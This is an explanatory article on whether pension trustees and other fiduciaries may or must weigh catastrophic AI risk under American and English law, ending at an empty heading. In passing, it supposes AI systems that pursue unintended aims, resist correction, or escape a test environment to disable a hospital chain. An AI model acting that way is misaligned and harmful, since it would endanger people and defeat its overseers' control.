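# Can Fiduciary Duties Be Redefined to Require Weighing Catastrophic AI Risk?

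## Who owes what to whom when money goes into an AI company?

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act in another's interests. Pension trustees, fund managers and company directors are all fiduciaries, and much of the money that reaches large companies passes through their hands. Some of it now goes to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The heads of several of these companies have publicly warned that the technology could end in catastrophe. Lawyers and investors therefore ask whether fiduciary law forbids, permits or requires trustees and directors to favor caution at such a company, and whether legislators could rewrite the law to require it.

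### Loyalty, prudence and care

Suppose a man dies and leaves $200,000 for his ten-year-old daughter, and his will puts his sister in charge of the money until the girl turns twenty-one. The sister is a trustee, and the girl is the beneficiary, the person for whom a fiduciary acts. Under the duty of loyalty, the sister must act for the girl, not for herself or outsiders. She cannot lend the money to her own restaurant on easy terms or give it to flood victims, because she holds it for the girl. Under the duty of prudence, she must make decisions with proper skill, information and process. If she puts everything into a friend's start-up after one conversation over dinner, she breaches that duty even if the start-up succeeds. If she takes advice, spreads the money widely and still loses a fifth of it in a crash, she has probably done nothing wrong. Lawyers usually call the duty of prudence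 "care" when a company director owes it.

A trustee who presses an AI company to slow down may be protecting her beneficiaries, who would suffer in a disaster along with everyone else. She may also be giving away some of their savings to benefit the rest of the world. Much of the legal argument is about which description fits.

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) writes the duties of loyalty and prudence into American pension law. Under the Act, available in govinfo's *Title 29—Labor*, a fiduciary must act "solely in the interest" of the plan's members and their beneficiaries, with no aim except to pay benefits and cover reasonable costs. The fiduciary must also be as careful as a prudent person "acting in a like capacity and familiar with such matters", so good intentions do not excuse a lack of expertise. Fiduciaries must diversify investments to reduce the risk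 of large losses, and must follow the plan's own documents where they are consistent with the Act. The federal government's *Pensions and retirement savings* describes these rules as standards for private-sector plans. Funds for teachers, police and other state and local employees come under state law, which often uses the same wording.

### Following one dollar

A nurse at a private hospital who pays a dollar into her pension plan is a beneficiary, and she owes nobody a duty about where the dollar goes. This is true even if the plan lets her pick her own investments, because under ERISA a saver does not become a fiduciary by controlling her own account.

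The plan's trustees owe loyalty and prudence to the nurse and to the other members and retirees. As trustees, they owe nothing to the hospital's patients, the public or the companies whose shares the plan holds. Few of the trustees pick shares themselves, and the Department of Labor's *Meeting Your Fiduciary Responsibilities* advises fiduciaries without investment expertise to hire someone who has it. Fiduciaries who hire an outside firm keep some responsibility for choosing that firm and for keeping it, according to the IRS's *Retirement plan fiduciary responsibilities*.

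The fund manager also owes duties, which depend on who its client is. If the manager runs a separate account for the plan, it will normally be an ERISA fiduciary toward the same members as the trustees. If the plan buys into a pooled fund alongside other investors, the manager's client is generally the fund itself, and the nurse is a further step away. The distance is greatest in private funds, the usual route into a company that has not listed its shares. *Saving for the future or threatening the future*, a Business and Human Rights Centre campaign briefing on pension money and military AI, explains that a venture capital firm makes the investment decisions as "general partner" but usually supplies less than 5% of the money. Pension funds and other institutions supply most of it as passive "limited partners". The general partner owes duties to the partnership and its investors, but Delaware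 law, under which many American funds organize, lets the partnership agreement cut those duties back.

When the manager buys shares in an AI company, the fund or the plan owns them, so the manager must use any votes they carry for its client's benefit. In an ordinary corporation, the company's directors owe loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders as a body. They owe the nurse nothing as a pension saver, and they need not ask how their decisions affect the other companies in her plan. The theory of universal ownership, the idea that very large, diversified investors depend on the whole economy, is an attempt to close this gap from the investors' side.

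Some AI companies have instead chosen to be public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is one. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, gives the benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. This widens what Anthropic's directors must consider, but it doesn't change the duties of a trustee who buys the shares. She must still justify the purchase by her own members' interests.

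### What a shareholder owes

As a rule, a shareholder as such owes no fiduciary duty to the company or the public. She may vote out of greed, principle or whim, and she may sell at any time. If the company injures people, they can sue it, but the shareholder ordinarily loses no more than she paid for her shares.

Controlling shareholders are a partial exception. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, a shareholder counts as a controller if they hold a majority of the votes, or a large minority together with real power over management. Courts there hold that controllers owe duties to the company and its other shareholders, mainly not to use their power to enrich themselves at the others' expense. At Anthropic, the co-founders are the most likely to fall under this exception because their single special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, though a separate trust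 chooses most of the directors. Even then, the duty protects other investors and gives no legal claim to members of the public who fear what the company is building.

Being a shareholder therefore carries few duties that could be redefined by a law that "obliges investors" to weigh catastrophic AI risk. Legislators can instead redefine the duty that a fiduciary investor already owes its own beneficiaries, by changing what serving the nurse's interests requires. Such a law would bind her trustees and, through them, the managers they hire, but not a rich individual or a technology company investing its own money. Legislators could also regulate AI companies directly, but that would be a different kind of law, with duties owed to the state and the public.

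### Forbidden, permitted, required

Suppose an AI company's shareholders must vote on whether to delay its next model until outside testers finish their work, which would reduce profit somewhat. If the law forbids the nurse's pension trustees to favor caution here, a yes vote breaches their duty, and a fund member could sue. If the law permits caution, they may vote either way as long as they decide properly, and a court will not interfere with the result. If the law requires caution, they breach their duty if they give it less weight than the law demands.

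Which of these answers applies can depend on the reason for the vote. A trustee who votes yes because a disaster would wreck the members' savings is in a stronger legal position than one who casts the same vote for humanity's sake.

"Required" can also mean either a duty to consider the risk or a duty to reach a cautious result. Under a duty to consider, trustees would have to inform themselves about the risk, take advice if they needed it, and weigh what they learned, but they could still vote no. Under a duty to reach a cautious result, the no vote would itself be the breach. The current duty of prudence is much closer to a duty to consider. The Department of Labor describes it as a duty that "focuses on the process for making fiduciary decisions" and recommends that fiduciaries document their decisions and the grounds for them. Extending that duty to a new subject would be a modest step.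 The obvious weakness is that trustees might satisfy it with a consultant's memo and a line in the minutes.

A duty to reach a particular result would constrain trustees more, but someone would have to decide in advance how much caution is enough and how much return a pension fund must give up for it. Such a duty would also strain the duty of loyalty, because it could require trustees to do something they judge will leave members poorer.

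### Which disasters count

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, very large economic destruction or permanent loss of human control. People might use an AI model to design a biological weapon or to attack banks and power grids. An AI system might also pursue aims its developers never intended and resist correction. Human extinction, the extreme case, is unusual in law because it would leave no beneficiaries, fund or court. A lesser disaster, such as an engineered virus that kills two million people, would leave pensioners who still need their money and a fund that has lost some of it. Fiduciary law has long experience with losses of that sort. Permanent loss of human control fits neither case well, since markets might keep working for some time afterward.

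A slump in AI shares is a familiar kind of investment risk, and trustees have to attend to it whether or not they think AI is dangerous. John (2026) reported in *There is no escaping* that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 47.5% between October 6 and November 20, 2026. A stake the size of the one CalPERS, the California public employees' fund, had reported in June would have dropped from about $11 billion to about $5.8 billion. Public pension funds must make up such losses, often with taxpayers' money.

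### Who holds the shares

Ordinary investors could not buy Anthropic's shares on a stock exchange until November 2026. On November 18 Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest initial public offering in history, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks running the sale also used their option to buy 147 million more shares, and when the offering closed on November 20 Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds at about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price.

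Technology companies already owned large stakes in AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that Amazon would own 14.6% and Google 13.4%, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. None of those shares carries a vote. Both companies also rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models and sell competing ones, so they have more at stake than the share price. Their directors owe their duties to Amazon and to Google's parent, Alphabet. At OpenAI, Microsoft held about 27% and a nonprofit foundation about 26% when the company reorganized in October 2025.

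Venture and sovereign funds invested through private funding rounds. GIC, which manages reserves for the government of Singapore, co-led Anthropic's May 2026 round with Capital Group, Coatue and three other firms (GIC, 2026). It is staying invested after the listing, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). Goldman Sachs Asset Management (2025) named the Qatar Investment Authority, funds affiliated with BlackRock and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan among the significant investors in the September 2025 round. Some of the buyers on such lists may have sold since.

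Pension money also reaches AI companies less visibly, through venture funds. The Business and Human Rights Centre linked at least 79 public and 103 private pension funds to a group of 32 companies that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The count covers the whole group, so it doesn't measure how many funds own a stake in any one developer. The amounts could be substantial. CalPERS alone had $8.73 billion in venture capital of all kinds, according to S&P Global (2026), and Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, expected some of the largest US public plans to profit from Anthropic's listing.

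The Danish pension fund PKA, which serves about 370,000 nurses, midwives, social workers and others, has put a figure on its gain from investing in Anthropic. It first invested two or three years before the listing and built up a stake costing some hundreds of millions of kroner. When the shares closed at $97 on the first day of trading, the stake was worth over 2 billion kroner more than PKA had paid, according to B.T.'s *Anthropics børsdebut udløser milliardgevinst til pensionskasse* (2026). The gain is about 0.4% of PKA's total assets of about 500 billion kroner, so it will not transform anyone's pension. But it shows that the duty of loyalty can conflict with caution, since PKA's members benefit when Anthropic grows fast.

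Since November 19, any fund manager has been able to buy Anthropic's voting shares on the open market, and funds that track a share index must buy them once the index admits the company. Ordinary portfolios already had a stake in frontier AI through companies such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. The broadest estimate for American public pensions comes from the Equable Institute, a pension research nonprofit. According to its November 4 figures, which John reported in December 2026, state and local funds held between $578.1 billion and $706.6 billion in AI-related companies, or 9% to 11% of their $6.42 trillion in assets.

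"AI-related" is a broad category. The largest single holding in it, at $47.3 billion, is Nvidia, which makes chips and does not chiefly develop frontier models. The estimate is also rough. Equable's Nvidia figure works out to about 0.7% of all state and local pension assets, while the Reason Foundation, a think tank, puts Nvidia at about 2.5% of the average public fund. Anthony Randazzo, who runs Equable, told John that many pension trustees do not know their full exposure to AI. Under a duty to consider the risk, those trustees would first have to find out what they own.

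## What must pension trustees weigh under the law as it stands?

American law already obliges pension trustees to find out what they own and what could go wrong with it. Section 404(a)(1) of ERISA (29 U.S.C. § 1104) requires a fiduciary to act with the "care, skill, prudence, and diligence" that a prudent person in the same job would use "under the circumstances then prevailing". Because the standard depends on prevailing circumstances, what it requires can change without new legislation. A trustee had no reason to ask about AI when ERISA passed in 1974, but a trustee whose fund now has a tenth of its money in AI-related companies does.

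The same section limits what she may do with the answer, because it requires her to act exclusively to provide benefits and cover reasonable costs. Whether she may favor caution about AI therefore depends largely on what "benefits" means and how closely courts examine her reasons.

### What counts as a benefit

State law governs private trusts, such as the one the aunt runs for her niece. Most states have enacted the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model statute that the Uniform Law Commission published in 1994. It requires the aunt to invest "as a prudent investor would" and "solely in the interest of the beneficiaries". She must consider general economic conditions, inflation, taxes and each investment's role in the portfolio, and make a reasonable effort to verify the facts. Courts judge each holding as part of the whole portfolio, so she can hold a small stake in a volatile AI company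 without being imprudent.

These rules are mostly defaults. The girl's father could have written in his will that the money must never go to AI companies, and the aunt would have had to obey. An employer can't set aside the rules this way for a pension plan, because ERISA overrides plan documents that conflict with it.

Lawyers call the requirement of undivided loyalty the sole-interest rule. In its traditional form, a trustee who acts partly to help someone else breaches her duty even if the beneficiary benefits. Suppose the aunt sells her niece's AI shares because she fears for humanity, and the price then halves. The niece is better off and has no loss to claim, but the aunt has still broken the rule, and a court could remove her. The usual justification is that beneficiaries can rarely find out what a trustee was thinking, so it is safer to forbid mixed motives.

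The Supreme Court addressed which interests count in *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014). Employees of Fifth Third, an Ohio bank, had put part of their retirement savings into its shares, which lost about three-quarters of their value in the financial crisis. They sued the plan's fiduciaries for keeping the shares. The fiduciaries argued that courts should presume that holding the shares was prudent, because Congress wanted workers to own stock in their employers. The justices unanimously rejected the presumption. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that "benefits" in ERISA refers to "financial benefits (such as retirement income)" and does not cover nonpecuniary ones, such as those supposed to come from employee ownership.

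Under *Dudenhoeffer*, the nurse's trustees can consider the risk of someone using AI to engineer a pandemic only for its effect on her retirement income, because her survival does not count as a benefit of the plan.

Another part of the decision protects trustees who do nothing about AI. The Court held that plaintiffs generally cannot prove imprudence by arguing that a fiduciary should have seen, from public information alone, that the market had mispriced a listed share. Because the warnings about AI are public, a member who sued her trustees for keeping Alphabet shares despite them would have to point to special circumstances that made the market price unreliable. The Court did not say what those might be. This reasoning protects trustees less when they invest through venture funds, because unlisted shares have no market price to rely on.

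### Two reasons for the same decision

In *Reconciling Fiduciary Duty and Social Conscience* (2020), Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff, law professors at Northwestern and Harvard, apply these rules to investing on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds. They distinguish "risk-return ESG", which uses such factors to improve returns for a given level of risk, from "collateral benefits ESG", which uses them to help third parties. A trustee who sells shares in a coal company because she expects new regulation to ruin it is practicing risk-return ESG, while one who sells them to reduce pollution is practicing collateral benefits ESG.

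Schanzenbach and Sitkoff conclude that American trust law permits ESG investing on two conditions. The trustee must reasonably believe that ESG investing will benefit the beneficiary directly by improving risk-adjusted returns, and that benefit must be her only motive. A trustee who avoids an AI developer because an accident could bring lawsuits, a government-ordered shutdown and a collapse in the share price meets both conditions. If she avoids it because the developer endangers the public, she breaches her duty of loyalty, even though her portfolio is the same.

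Some advocates of ESG investing go further and argue that prudence requires every trustee to use these factors. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff reject this. Prudence does not commit trustees to any particular strategy, and a trustee may buy an index fund, which holds companies without regard to their conduct. The evidence that ESG factors improve returns is mixed and varies by factor and period. Where share prices already reflect a risk, trading on it earns no extra return. If other investors' dislike of a company has pushed its share price too low, a prudent trustee might buy the shares.

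These arguments are strong against a duty to sell or avoid particular companies, but weaker against a duty to consider AI risk, because a trustee can consider it and still choose the index fund. A general duty to use "ESG" is also hard to define because the label covers dozens of unrelated topics, but AI risk is a narrower subject. The point about prices does apply to AI risk, and *Dudenhoeffer* gives it legal force.

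### The pilot and the index funds

Bryan Spence, a pilot at American Airlines, brought the best-known test of the loyalty rule. He sued the airline and its employee benefits committee in a federal court in Texas on behalf of more than 100,000 plan members. Their money was mostly in ordinary funds, but he objected to how the shares in those funds were voted. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, managed much of the plan's money and used the shares to press companies on climate change and other ESG goals. In 2021, for example, it voted for dissident directors at ExxonMobil who wanted the company to prepare for a decline in oil. Spence argued that the committee should never have let BlackRock use the plan's shares this way.

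In January 2025, after a trial, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the defendants had breached the duty of loyalty but not the duty of prudence. The committee met regularly, took outside advice and monitored its managers at least as carefully as other large plans did. O'Connor criticized these industry practices, but ERISA's standard of prudence is how others in a like capacity would act, so he could not find the committee imprudent for following them.

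BlackRock owned about 5% of American's shares and held about $400 million of its debt, and the airline had ESG goals of its own. O'Connor found that these interests had influenced the people overseeing the plan, who let BlackRock's voting go unchallenged. He concluded that they had breached their duty of loyalty by failing to act solely for the members.

The Spence plaintiffs won no damages because they had not proved that the votes cost the plan money. In September 2025 O'Connor instead issued an injunction that barred voting and engagement on the plan's behalf for non-financial ends. It also required the airline to add independent members to the committee and to certify each year that the plan pursues only financial objectives.

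The decision came from one trial judge, and other courts need not follow it. But the conflict he described is common, because the big index managers own several percent of almost every large listed company in America. The same reasoning would also apply to fiduciaries who oppose caution for the wrong reason. For example, a cloud-computing company's pension committee would be putting the employer's interests ahead of the members' if it voted against safety limits at an AI developer to protect a large customer.

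### The Labor Department changes its mind, repeatedly

The Department of Labor interprets ERISA through regulations and guidance. Its view of social factors has "ping-ponged for decades", according to Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Announces Intent to Replace Biden-Era ESG Rule* (2025). A timeline in Latham & Watkins' *US Government Reopens Discussion of Private Pension Investments Expectations* dates the department's basic regulation on investment duties to 1979.

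The Department of Labor has repeatedly changed its guidance on shareholder voting. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor Guidance and Regulations on the Exercise of Shareholder Rights* (2026) traces this guidance back to 1988, when the Department told the cosmetics company Avon that voting a plan's shares is a fiduciary act. In 1994 the Department accepted that fiduciaries could press companies to change if they expected this to raise the investment's value after costs. In 2008 it told them to consider only factors related to the investment's value. In 2016 it largely restored the 1994 guidance because it believed the 2008 version had discouraged fiduciaries from voting. In 2018 it suggested that fiduciaries who spend plan money on influencing a company might need a documented comparison of costs and expected gains.

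In 2020, the first Trump administration turned guidance into binding rules. The Department of Labor's *Financial Factors in Selecting Plan Investments* required fiduciaries to choose investments on "pecuniary factors" alone. The Biden administration declined to enforce the 2020 rules and replaced them in 2022 with the department's *Prudence and Loyalty in Selecting Plan Investments and Exercising Shareholder Rights*, under which relevant factors "may include the economic effects of climate change".

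A line-by-line comparison by the law firm Groom Law Group (2022) shows that the two rules differ less than the dispute over them suggests. The 2020 rule defined a pecuniary factor as anything a fiduciary prudently expected to have a material effect on an investment's risk or return over a suitable period. Neither rule mentions AI, but a serious danger from AI could meet that definition. Both rules barred fiduciaries from giving up returns or taking extra risk for unrelated goals. Both also had a tiebreaker for financially equal investments, though only the 2020 rule required fiduciaries to document why they had used it.

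Twenty-five states sued over the 2022 rule in January 2023. Two months later, both houses of Congress voted to cancel it, but President Biden vetoed the measure. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal judge upheld the rule in February 2025. The second Trump administration decided to replace it anyway, and a draft replacement had reached the White House for review by June 30, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Summer 2026 ESG Investing Update* (2026).

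The Department unveiled the proposal on November 23. Almazora (2026) reports in *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* that it would delete the reference to ESG factors, abolish the tiebreaker and end a provision that lets employers consider workers' preferences when choosing funds. It would also apply the loyalty standard expressly to voting and to talks with companies. An official said an ESG fund would "very rarely" suit a retirement plan. The changes would affect few plans at first, since only about 5% of 401(k) plans offered an ESG fund in 2025.

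Weinberg (2026), in *News & Commentary*, a daily digest of labor law, probably overstates the proposal's effect in describing it as prohibiting plans from taking ESG factors into account. Even with the mention of climate change deleted, the statute would still require fiduciaries to weigh any financially material risk, such as the flooding of a factory. The change would most affect trustees who wanted to use concern about AI as a tiebreaker or who relied on their members' wishes.

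The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2022 text remains in force until the Department adopts a final rule. Neither version gives trustees much lasting certainty, because courts now decide for themselves what ERISA means. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

Congress could stop the back-and-forth by writing a standard into ERISA. On January 15, 2026, the House approved H.R. 2988, the *Protecting Prudent Investment of Retirement Savings Act*, by 213 votes to 205, with three Democrats in favor, one of whom said he had voted yes by mistake, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Approves Bill Blocking ESG Factors From Worker 401(k)s* (2026). The bill's stated aim, in the House-passed text, is "to specify requirements concerning the consideration of pecuniary and non-pecuniary factors". The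 Congressional Research Service explains that, when voting shares, fiduciaries would have to follow the plan's economic interests, consider costs, evaluate material facts and keep records. The bill would also make clear that they need not vote every share.

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on January 26, as FastDemocracy's *Protecting Prudent Investment of Retirement Savings Act* records. A companion bill from Senator Bill Cassidy had already stalled there, according to PLANADVISER's *White House Reviews DOL's Alternate ESG Rule*. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they become law first.

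### More room in Britain

English law starts from nearly the same rule. In *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), half of the trustees of the mineworkers' pension scheme came from the National Union of Mineworkers, led by its president, Arthur Scargill. They refused to approve an investment plan unless the fund stopped adding to its overseas investments, gradually sold its existing ones, and avoided energy industries that competed with coal. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, found them in breach of their duties. He held that when a trust exists to provide financial benefits, the beneficiaries' best interests are normally their best financial interests.

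The union trustees argued that a healthier coal industry would be good for the scheme's members, which resembles the case for caution about AI. Megarry thought the connection too speculative and remote, especially as many beneficiaries had left the industry or were miners' widows. He accepted that if all the beneficiaries were adults with strict moral objections to, say, alcohol or armaments, making money from such things might not benefit them, but he expected such cases to be rare.

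The Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, concluded in *Fiduciary Duties of Investment Intermediaries* (2014) that trustees should take financially material factors into account, however those factors are labelled. Trustees may also act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think that members would share it and the decision does not risk significant financial detriment to the fund. They may be able to act if most members object to an investment and the rest do not mind, but where members disagree strongly, trustees should consider only financial factors.

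A British fund that wanted to avoid one AI developer on moral grounds could probably meet the legal requirement to avoid a risk of significant financial detriment, because a single company rarely makes much difference to a diversified portfolio. Avoiding every company with a frontier model would exclude some of the largest companies in any global share index, so that risk would be much harder to dismiss. Trustees would also need good evidence of members' views, since many members may be worried about AI and still want their pension fund to profit from it.

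Charity trustees have more freedom than pension trustees. In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), the trustees of two family charities, whose purposes included protecting the environment, asked the High Court to approve a policy of avoiding companies out of line with the Paris climate agreement. The policy could exclude more than half of publicly traded companies. The judge approved it, holding that charity trustees who reasonably conclude that an investment conflicts with their charity's purposes may exclude it after they balance the seriousness of the conflict against any likely financial loss. On this reasoning, a charity that exists to reduce the dangers of AI could refuse to own shares in AI developers, even at some financial loss. Pension trustees cannot use the same argument, because the purpose of their trust is to pay pensions.

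### Why courts look at process

Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, judges assess a decision on the facts at the time "and not by hindsight". Under both the 2020 and 2022 versions of the Labor Department's regulation, a fiduciary satisfies the duty of prudence if she gives "appropriate consideration" to the facts she "knows or should know are relevant" and then acts accordingly. The Department's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026), a safe harbor proposed in March 2026 for fiduciaries who choose the funds on a 401(k) menu, takes the same approach. Compliance depends on "process, not product", according to Seyfarth's *DOL Proposes Rule Clarifying ERISA Fiduciary Duties in Selecting 401(k) Investment Options* (2026).

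This makes a duty to consider AI risk much easier to establish than a duty to act on it. A judge can check whether trustees considered the risk by reading the minutes and the advisers' reports, without forming her own opinion about AI. To hold that they should have sold their shares, she would have to find that no reasonable trustee could have kept them. Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ enormously, and in *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022) the Supreme Court told judges to respect "the range of reasonable judgments a fiduciary may make". One fund could therefore sell and another hold after studying the same evidence, and both would be within the law.

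Considering a risk can oblige trustees to act on what they find. Trustees who commission a report, agree with its finding that a holding is a bad investment for members and then keep it out of inertia have not "acted accordingly". The report would then be evidence against them, although it would have protected them if they had reached a reasoned conclusion.

Members may find the duty hard to enforce. In *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (English Court of Appeal, 1992), a bank acting as trustee had misunderstood its investment powers for decades and had failed to review the portfolio regularly. The beneficiary still lost because she could not prove that a competent trustee would have left her better off. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020) that retirees whose plan promised them a fixed pension, and who had received every payment, could not sue over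 alleged mismanagement because they had lost nothing themselves. The Labor Department can still bring a case if its leaders choose to.

### Public funds answer to voters too

The law professors Fisch and Schwartz write in *The Singular Role of Public Pension Funds in Corporate Governance* that state law governs public pension funds, but that in practice the funds are still held to ERISA's exclusive-benefit rule. Courts have mostly rejected challenges to the funds' social and political investment decisions, but have repeated that managers must serve the members' economic interests.

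One of those challenges is the closest American precedent for accepting a poor investment to prevent a wider disaster. In 1975 New York City was close to bankruptcy, and the trustees of its teachers' pension fund agreed to buy city bonds that ordinary investors did not want. In *Withers v. Teachers' Retirement System* (1978), a federal judge upheld the purchase because the city was the fund's main source of money and the trustees had acted to protect the fund. Trustees worried about AI could argue that they too are protecting their fund from a wider collapse. But New York's pension funds were large enough to help keep the city solvent, whereas one fund's sale of AI shares would not prevent a catastrophe.

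Public funds differ in that legislators can give them instructions. Several states barred their funds from buying tobacco, alcohol and gambling stocks in the 1970s, and many legislatures restricted investment in companies doing business with South Africa in the 1980s. Maine ordered its fund to divest from fossil fuels in 2021. Fisch and Schwartz's full article also describes how much power individual officials can have. New York State's elected comptroller alone decides how to invest and vote a fund of almost $268 billion, within a list of approved investments. A state could tell its fund to weigh catastrophic AI risk without waiting for Congress, just as some states have told theirs to ignore social factors.

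Fisch and Schwartz want the law to go further and have managers of public pension funds owe their duties to the fund itself, not its members. Members of these funds receive fixed pensions whatever the investments earn, and taxpayers make up any shortfall. Managers could then pursue public goals openly instead of making what they call "disingenuous arguments about long-term returns". Courts don't have to accept this proposal.

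The weakness of the proposal is that lower returns can add to a pension plan's shortfall, which can mean higher contributions from current employees and higher taxes. The average American plan had 78.1% of the money it needed, according to one report that Fisch and Schwartz cite. But taxpayers would also suffer in an AI catastrophe, so a legislature that accepted slightly lower returns in exchange for caution would at least be deciding for the people who would bear both the shortfall and the catastrophe.

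British local-government funds have a similar public character but less political freedom. In *Palestine Solidarity Campaign* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down government guidance that stopped them from pursuing boycotts contrary to British foreign policy. Lord Wilson nevertheless described the authorities that run the funds as quasi-trustees who should act in the members' best interests.

### Studying, voting and selling

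The law plainly allows the nurse's trustees to ask their advisers to report on the dangers of AI and on how much of the plan depends on AI companies, provided the cost is reasonable for a plan of its size. For a plan with large AI holdings, prudence probably already requires some such inquiry, even if no one uses the word "catastrophic". How much inquiry it requires is less certain, because ERISA compares trustees with their peers. O'Connor excused American's committee partly because other plans behaved the same way. If few pension funds study AI risk, a court is unlikely to fault one that does not, but that excuse weakens as more large funds start to study it.

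Trustees may lawfully vote to delay the developer's next model until outside testers have finished if they reasonably conclude that the delay serves the members' financial interests. They might decide that a rushed release could lead to lawsuits or a ban that would cost shareholders more than the delay. They should record that reasoning, because after *Spence* a file full of statements about protecting humanity would help a plaintiff. They are not obliged to vote for the delay, but they could be required to vote, because the 2022 rule bars policies that stop trustees from voting when they expect a significant effect on the investment or on the plan's portfolio.

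A trustee who sells the shares to slow AI down, despite believing they will outperform, breaches ERISA. The same was true under the 2020 and 2022 rules, and the November proposal would not change that. If she concludes that the market has underestimated the danger and that members would do better elsewhere, she may sell, even for less than the plan paid, though after *Dudenhoeffer* a court is unlikely to rule that she had to. A British trustee could sell for moral reasons within the Law Commission's limits, and a state fund could do so if its legislature ordered it.

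## Does a catastrophic AI risk count as a financial risk?

After *Dudenhoeffer*, the nurse's trustees may consider the dangers of AI only for their effect on her retirement income. They therefore need to know whether those dangers are financially material, meaning likely enough and damaging enough to returns that a reasonable investor would consider them.

An unlikely event can be material if the loss would be large enough. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company's denial of merger talks, the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event to investors depends on both its probability and its size. The case concerned corporate disclosure, but the same reasoning applies to a pension fund. A 1-in-200 chance each year of losing 60% of the portfolio costs 0.3% a year on average, and American workers regularly sue their retirement plans over fee differences of that size.

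A trustee also needs to know whether different investments would reduce the loss, and that depends on the disaster she has in mind.

### A ruined company, a damaged economy and extinction

Suppose a developer's model escapes a test environment and disables a hospital chain. Patients die, their families sue, the government bans the model and the developer's shares become worthless. A fund with 1% of its money in the developer loses that 1%. Trustees have always faced losses like this, and they limit them by spreading the money across many companies.

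Spreading investments across companies protects investors less if an accident at one AI developer also hurts its rivals. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". American public pension funds hold about a tenth of their assets in AI-related companies, so they would lose about 5% of their total assets if those shares halved in value.

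If someone used an AI model to design a virus that killed two million people, or to keep a national power grid down for weeks, airlines, banks and shops would all lose money, and so would every fund that owned their shares. Spreading investments does not remove this kind of risk, called systematic risk, because it affects the whole market at once. Some companies would still lose much more than others, so the choice of shares matters.

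Extinction would leave a pension fund with no members to pay and no market in which to sell. If humans permanently lost control but survived and kept their property, a trustee could treat the loss as an economy-wide disaster from which prices never recover. Otherwise, it would amount to extinction for the fund.

Legislators use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller events. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, a single incident can qualify if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic (2026) recommended a similar definition for federal law in June. An incident of that size could ruin a developer but barely affect a large fund. A stake in Nvidia as big as the one CalPERS reported in June would have lost about $5 billion in six weeks this autumn.

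### Two portfolios

In a hypothetical example, portfolio A holds many AI companies and returns 10% over the year, while portfolio B holds few and returns 8%. A dollar in A becomes $1.10 and a dollar in B becomes $1.08.

If we add a 1% chance that everyone dies during the year, leaving both portfolios worth nothing, A's expected value is 0.99 × 1.10, or 1.089, and B's is 0.99 × 1.08, or 1.069, so A is still ahead.

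If the risk is instead a 5% chance of a disaster short of extinction, in which A loses 60% and B loses 10%, the expected value of A becomes (0.95 × 1.10) + (0.05 × 0.40), or 1.065. The expected value of B is higher, at (0.95 × 1.08) + (0.05 × 0.90), or 1.071.

| Expected value of $1 after a year | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster possible | 1.100 | 1.080 |
| 1% chance of extinction | 1.089 | 1.069 |
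| 5% chance of a lesser disaster | 1.065 | 1.071 |

A risk of extinction multiplies the expected value of both portfolios by the same number, so it can't change which is worth more unless extinction is certain. This is true even if members are risk-averse, because a dead member is no better off for having held B. Extinction risk therefore gives a trustee no reason to pick one share over another, as long as extinction is equally likely whether the shares would otherwise have risen or fallen. She does have a reason to want the risk reduced. Cutting it from 1% to 0.5% would add about half a cent to the expected value of each dollar in either portfolio, though one fund can rarely achieve that alone.

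The lesser disaster matters for ordinary portfolio choice, but how much depends on the inputs. With these returns and losses, B becomes the better choice once the annual probability passes about 3.8%. If members mind a loss more the less they have left, which economists often model with a logarithm, the threshold falls to about 2.2%. Both are high for a single year, since a 3.8% annual chance makes a disaster more likely than not within 25 years. A trustee who put the chance at 0.5% a year would stay with A. But if A returned only 8.2%, the threshold would fall to 0.4% and she would switch to B. She needs to estimate the probability, the difference in losses, and the return she gives up by choosing B.

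### Growth against survival

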